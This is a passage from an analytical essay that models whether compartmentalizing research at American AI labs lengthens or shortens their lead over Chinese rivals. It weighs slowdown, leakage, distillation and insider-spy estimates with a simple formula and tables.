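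The same abilities make open access more valuable to research. After ten weeks of unplanned conversations, Dr. Chen had only a 64% chance of meeting someone who knew why her training runs were failing. An assistant that could search every team's notes might find the cause in minutes, if someone had written it down, and could tell her if another team had already tried her next experiment. It could do neither if the lab restricted it to her own team's files.

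Suppose the assistant saves a researcher four hours in a 40-hour week, and half of that saving comes from other teams' material. If the lab restricted access to that material, she would lose two hours, or 5% of her working time, plus any time spent waiting for permission. These figures are invented. The real loss would depend on how often useful answers come from other compartments, which a lab could estimate from its search records.

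A compromise would be to let the assistant search everything but tell Dr. Chen only whether another compartment has a relevant result. She could then formally request a result she wouldn't otherwise have known to ask for. But twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between about a million possibilities, so a patient spy might use the answers to reconstruct a secret setting. The lab could limit the number of such questions and have someone review unusual patterns. The assistant can also keep a record of every question, which Groves didn't have when physicists talked at lunch.

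### No figures before and after

No lab appears to have published a comparison of its research speed before and after it limited access to information. OpenAI had at least two chances to make one, when it restricted o1 to a "tent" of approved staff and when it replaced its all-or-nothing access rule with narrower permissions. It could have compared how long staff waited for access, and how often they repeated a tented team's experiments, before and after each change.

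During the same period the labs hired quickly, bought more chips and gave researchers better AI tools, any of which could hide a slowdown in a year-to-year comparison. A lab would learn more by introducing compartments to different teams at different times and comparing the teams that have them with those still waiting.

Even a lab that had measured the loss might not want to reveal it. A large figure could discourage recruits, and the details might help an attacker work out where the barriers are. Amodei gave a similar reason in 2023 for saying little about Anthropic's compute multipliers. He said more detail could let an adversary counteract the company's measures.

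## When secrecy preserves more lead than it costs

Even without a measured slowdown, we can calculate how much compartments could slow a lab before they stop helping its lead. That depends mainly on how fast its rival would progress without copying, and on how much of that copying the compartments can stop. Suppose compartments slow a lab by 10%. To lengthen the lead, they have to stop more than 20% of all leakage if the rival would progress at half the lab's normal pace without copying, and more than 50% if it would progress at 80% of that pace.

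Chinese labs seem to gain most from distillation, which means training on the answers of American models, and compartments hardly affect that. If so, compartments that slowed research by 10% would probably shorten America's lead. The case for compartments would be stronger if American labs first stopped distillation or could keep the slowdown to a few percent.

### Aschenbrenner's 90 percent

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner defended strict security against the objection that it would slow American labs too much. He believed those labs were far ahead of China's in algorithms. He argued that America would do better to keep that lead and progress at 90% of its normal speed than to progress at full speed "with everything instantly stolen".

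Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes total theft without the restrictions and no theft with them. If those were the only two possibilities, he would be right, because a lab that immediately loses every idea has no lead in ideas, however fast it works. But he also cited a security expert who thought that, even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the model weights if it made this its top priority.

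When theft is partial, it is less obvious whether secrecy helps a lab keep its lead. For a lab that is a year ahead, rules that slow research by 10% break even only if they cut the leakage rate by ten percentage points, for example from 30% to 20%.

### A formula for the lead

A simple formula can replace the all-or-nothing comparison. It is an original illustration, not something Aschenbrenner or RAND proposed. Let the leader's normal pace be 1, meaning one year of progress per year, and use four letters for the other quantities:

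- *c* is the slowdown.
- *r* is the rival's own pace, the progress it would make each year without the leader's ideas.
- *L* is the leakage rate.
- *G* is the lead in years.

Each year the leader advances by 1 − *c*. The rival advances by *r* through its own work and by *L* × *G* through leaks, so:

yearly change in *G* = 1 − *c* − *r* − *L* × *G*

A longer lead gives the rival more to copy, so the lead levels off at (1 − *c* − *r*) / *L*, where leaks cancel out the leader's speed advantage.

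For example, if *r* and *L* are both 0.5 and there is no slowdown, the lead settles at 12 months. Compartments that slow the leader by 10% and cut leakage by 40% raise the lead to 16 months. If they cut leakage by only 10%, the lead falls to about 11 months.

Compartments increase the leader's settled lead only if the fraction of leakage they stop is larger than the fraction of the leader's speed advantage they remove. Without compartments, the settled lead is (1 − *r*) / *L*. With compartments that stop a fraction *q* of leakage, it is (1 − *c* − *r*) / (*L* × (1 − *q*)), which is larger only if *q* is greater than *c* / (1 − *r*). Here 1 − *r* is what the leader gains on its rival each year before leaks, and the slowdown subtracts *c* from that gain.

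The table gives the share of leakage that compartments must exceed.

| Slowdown | Rival's own pace 0.5 | Rival's own pace 0.8 | Rival's own pace 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | No cut is enough |
| 17% | 33% | 83% | No cut is enough |

If compartmentalizing slows the lab by 10% and its rival works at 0.9 times the lab's original speed, the two progress equally fast, so any remaining leakage eventually eliminates the lead. Even perfect secrecy would only keep the lead at its current length.

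This test omits the leakage rate, which matters in the short run. Compartments save *q* × *L* × *G* of lead in the coming year and lose *c* by slowing research, so they help immediately only if the first figure is larger. A lab that is a year ahead and leaks 20% of its lead annually would have to stop more than half the leakage to justify a 10% slowdown.

The two tests agree if the lead has stopped changing. If it is still growing, there is less to steal now than there will be later, so compartments can shorten the lead at first and lengthen it only later, possibly after the race has ended.

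### How waits add up

The cases give no reliable value for *c*, but a lab could estimate part of it by counting delays.

Suppose a project takes 100 working days and needs information from other compartments ten times, with a two-day wait for each approval. The project now takes 120 days, which reduces the team's speed by about 17%. If the team can do other useful work during half of the waiting time, the reduction is about 9%. Neither figure includes lost follow-on innovation.

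### How far ahead American labs are

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to ten months behind the best American ones. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect.

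The gap also depends on the tests used. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He said Chinese labs appeared to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

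According to Business Today (2026), however, Stanford's AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", because the top American model was only 2.7% ahead in March. A small difference in score can still take months to make up.

Even the conversion from scores to months is uncertain. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months, or 8 index points, behind closed ones since January 2026. It also reports that the best models have improved by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points should take almost seven months. New models arrive in jumps, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so the measured gap depends on whether analysts compare a model with the nearest better one, the nearest worse one or a smooth trend.

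ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the public gap because American labs use their newest models internally before releasing them. The amount of leakage that compartments must stop to lengthen the settled lead depends only on *c* and *r*, so these disagreements don't change it. The calculations below use seven months.

### How fast China would go alone

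Nobody has measured *r*, but estimates of China's dependence on American labs help narrow it down. In a calculation reported by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months by distillation.

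Suppose Chinese labs lost access to all American ideas today and fell from seven months behind to 13.5 months behind. If the gap took one year to grow that much, their own pace would be about 0.46 of America's. Over two years it would be 0.73, and over three, 0.82. A range of 0.5 to 0.8 is therefore plausible. If the lead has settled at seven months, a pace of 0.5 implies a leakage rate of 86% a year, and a pace of 0.8 implies 34%.

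*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that labs with less computing power are unlikely to innovate faster than labs with more, which also fits a pace below 1. The richer labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. But the range could still be wrong. If computing power grows equally fast in both countries, IFP's method implies that a Chinese lab without access to American ideas would stay 13 months behind. Its pace would then be 1, and any permanent slowdown in America would eventually eliminate the lead.

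The same method also makes a slowdown look less harmful if it acts like a loss of computing power. If a 16-fold difference in computing power corresponds to 13 months, wasting a tenth of its computing power sets the leader back about half a month once, rather than 1.2 months every year. Waiting for approvals probably acts more like a loss of speed than a loss of computing power, but some duplicated work mainly wastes computing power.

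IFP's figures also imply that better American algorithms add almost nothing to the lead. Computing power adds 13 months and distillation takes away 6.5, which leaves 6.5 months, close to the whole observed gap. Aschenbrenner thought those algorithms could eventually be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. Either Chinese labs already get most of the ideas, as he feared, or they invent equally good ones, and secrecy could help only in the first case.

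### The leaks compartments can reach

Multiplying the share of leakage that compartments can affect by the fraction of it they stop gives an estimate of *q*. If 40% of leakage comes from spies and talkative staff, and compartments stop half of that, *q* is 20%.

Compartmentalization does not prevent distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites an Anthropic report that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, says that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented large-scale distillation by several named Chinese organizations.

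Spies and departing staff take other ideas. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists training environments bought from American suppliers as another channel. It also includes smuggled chips, but in the formula these raise the rival's own pace, not the leakage rate, because chips are not ideas.

ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs gain somewhat more than 6.5 months from all these routes. If the total is eight months, distillation accounts for about 80% of leakage. Compartments could then affect at most the other 20%, and less in practice, because that share includes purchased data and published blog posts. If they stopped half of that 20%, *q* would be 10%, too low to justify a 10% slowdown at any value of *r*.

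A lab could instead try to stop distillation, which does not require its researchers to keep secrets from one another. The next table assumes that distillation defences remove 90% of the benefit rivals get from distillation without slowing research, and that compartments stop half of the remaining 20% of leakage but slow research by 10%.

| Measures | Settled lead if rival's own pace is 0.5 | Settled lead if rival's own pace is 0.8 |
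|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months |
| Compartments only | 6 months | 4 months |
| Distillation defences only | 25 months | 25 months |
| Both | 31 months | 19 months |

Once distillation has mostly stopped, compartments can address a much larger share of the remaining leaks. They then lengthen the lab's lead over the slower rival but still shorten its lead over the faster one.

These leads would take years to develop. After one year of distillation defences alone, the lead would be only 9 to 11 months. In the more favourable column, a lab that introduced compartments at the same time as the defences would have a shorter lead for about four years than with the defences alone. Compartments would preserve more lead each year than they lost by slowing research only once the lead passed 14 months, so it would be better to wait until then to introduce them.

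Anthropic claims that stopping distillation and closing loopholes in export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Neither policy requires a lab to compartmentalize its research, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in both.

The defences may also work less well than the table assumes. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue. But the benefit to distillers does not necessarily fall in proportion. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, while distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes only about 4 billion. A 90% cut would still leave MiniMax with 10 billion. According to ChinaTalk, a coding model's users can also see the actions it takes, even if the lab hides its reasoning.

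Distillation's 80% share of leakage could be an overestimate, because a lab can count suspicious messages but may never detect a successful spy. If compartments stop half of the leakage they reach and slow research by 10%, they need to reach 40% of all leakage to help against a rival with a pace of 0.5. Against a rival with a pace of 0.8, they would not help even if they reached all of it.

### Spies among a thousand staff

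The best-known estimate of how many spies a lab might have is in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, which imagines a race between a leading American lab and a Chinese one. Dean relied partly on anonymous polls at security workshops. He estimated that about 1,000 employees of a leading American lab had fairly broad access to its algorithmic secrets, and expected about 2,000 to have it in 2026. In the scenario, the lab then cuts the number to about 200 and later to 100.

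These employees would not have to smuggle out much. Dean treats 1 kilobyte a month of the most important information, about half a page of text, as a serious leak. He says a model's weights, at 2 terabytes, are about a million times larger, but the ratio between his two figures is actually two billion.

Dean assumed that 0.5% of the employees with access were spies or were leaking under pressure, rising to 1% in 2026. If each employee is equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, then cutting the number with access reduces the chance that at least one is compromised by a smaller percentage than the cut in staff.

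| Staff with access | Expected spies at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 63% |

If a single spy can take everything, cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 reduces the risk by only about 60%. Dividing the remaining staff into five compartments of 20 could help much more. Each compartment would have a 10% chance of containing a spy, so on average the lab would lose about a tenth of its secrets. But each group of 20 would have to work without everyone else's ideas.

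Dean based the 0.5% rate roughly on the Manhattan Project. That is a weak basis for a forecast, since historians know only about the spies who were eventually identified, and some of those were technicians rather than senior scientists. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because if only 100 people know the secrets, a foreign intelligence service can concentrate on recruiting them. Dean expected stricter vetting and greater Chinese effort to roughly cancel out.

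His staff cuts also depend on AI systems doing most of the research by then. A lab that still needs 1,000 researchers would lose much more than 10% of its speed if it gave access to only 100.

### One lab acting alone

A lab's closest competitor is often another American company with similar talent and computing power. *r* is close to 1 against such a rival, so almost any slowdown loses more lead than secrecy can preserve. If two labs are level and one adopts compartments that slow it by 10%, it will be 1.2 months behind after a year, unless the secrets it protects are unusually valuable.

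Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons. Each lab has a reason to avoid the slowdown, but he thought the country would benefit if they all accepted it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) makes a similar argument about security in general. It says protection against the most capable states would be too expensive for any single company, and that air-gapped networks could slow development and put off people used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

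One lab's secrecy also protects little if its competitors know the same things. Suppose three labs have independently found the same training method, and each has a 50% chance of leaking it to China within a year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 88%. If one lab halves its risk, that chance falls only to 81%. If all three do, it falls to 58%.

A secrecy law that covered every American lab would not put any one of them at a disadvantage to the others. It would still slow the whole country in the race with China, so the rules would have to stop enough leakage to justify the slowdown. Labs would also share fewer ideas with each other, and the country would lose whatever those ideas would have contributed at other labs.

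### Acting early or late

Aschenbrenner argues for tightening security early to avoid a more damaging crackdown later. He assumes that the government will eventually demand strict security, perhaps just before AI surpasses humans. AI Frontiers agrees that companies cannot set up good security quickly, since they have to check every hardware component and software supplier.

The case for adopting secrecy rules early depends on how severe a later crackdown would be. A lab that accepts a 5% slowdown for three years loses 1.8 months of progress, the same as a lab that waits and then works 30% slower for six months. A lab that waits therefore preserves more of its lead unless the crackdown is at least that severe or early rules would have prevented enough leaks in the meantime. The stand-down at Los Alamos suggests that an abrupt stop can cause large losses, but the laboratory suffered them only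 once.

Some preparations are worth making before a lab restricts access. The lab can separate its code into projects, record who uses which files and build the software that would enforce compartments. This work doesn't stop researchers from talking to each other, and it would make later restrictions less disruptive. Vetting also takes time, so starting it early can avoid leaving hundreds of people idle while they wait.

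A lab also has reasons to delay compartmentalizing. Compartments preserve more when the lead is longer, and by waiting, the lab may learn which ideas matter most. But it cannot recover an idea that has leaked, so a lab that has just made an unusually valuable discovery has a much stronger reason to restrict access immediately.

### Whether the slowdown compounds

A constant 10% slowdown does not compound when measured in time, even though research builds on earlier research. After five years, the lab is where it would otherwise have been after four and a half. The loss in capability can still grow quickly. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the slower lab will have 29% less of it after five years than it would have had.

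The slowdown could also increase as AI speeds up research. In the example of the ten approvals, the project needed 100 days of work and 20 days of waiting. If AI tools reduce the work to 20 days but people still take 20 days to approve the requests, then under the same rules waiting rises from 17% to 50% of the project's total time.

A lab might avoid this by letting AI systems handle routine approvals. Dean expects AI to take over much of the surveillance and security decision-making in his scenario. Compartments could then slow researchers less as research accelerates, but the lab would be relying on those systems to judge which ideas its researchers need.

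### What a longer lead is for

A longer lead is useful only if it produces a better outcome, and the main benefit Aschenbrenner saw was safety. He argued that a lead of one or two years would let America take an extra six months to make sure a superhuman AI was safe, while a lead of one or two months would be too short for that.

ChinaTalk argues that America could slow down without losing its lead, because Chinese labs rely on copying and would have less to copy. The formula partly supports this. If the lead has settled at seven months, a permanent 10% slowdown with no reduction in leakage shortens it to 5.6 months when *r* is 0.5, or 3.5 months when *r* is 0.8, after which it stops shrinking. A lab may therefore have some time for safety work even without compartments.

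Stronger secrecy could also intensify the AI race. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies and countries have more reason to invest in AI if nobody can steal the result. Its author admits that this fits the evidence poorly, because investors were already giving OpenAI tens of billions of dollars when its models were probably not secure against theft by states. The post also leaves out the danger of criminals misusing stolen models, which is a separate reason to protect them.

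Rivals may respond to secrecy by copying less. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly thought copying could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leader. If American secrecy pushed more Chinese labs towards original research, it would reduce leakage but raise *r*.

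A fairly small response from the rival could cancel the benefit. Suppose compartments slow the lab's research by 10% and halve leakage, which would lengthen its settled lead by 60% against a rival with a pace of 0.5. If the rival raised its pace to 0.65 in response, the lead would be no longer than it was without compartments.

A lab with a longer lead also won't necessarily use the extra time for safety. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, saying that America is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". An official who thinks this way might want the lab to use the time to get further ahead. To use it for safety, the lab would also have to slow down while its American competitors kept going, the same problem it faces if it adopts compartments alone.
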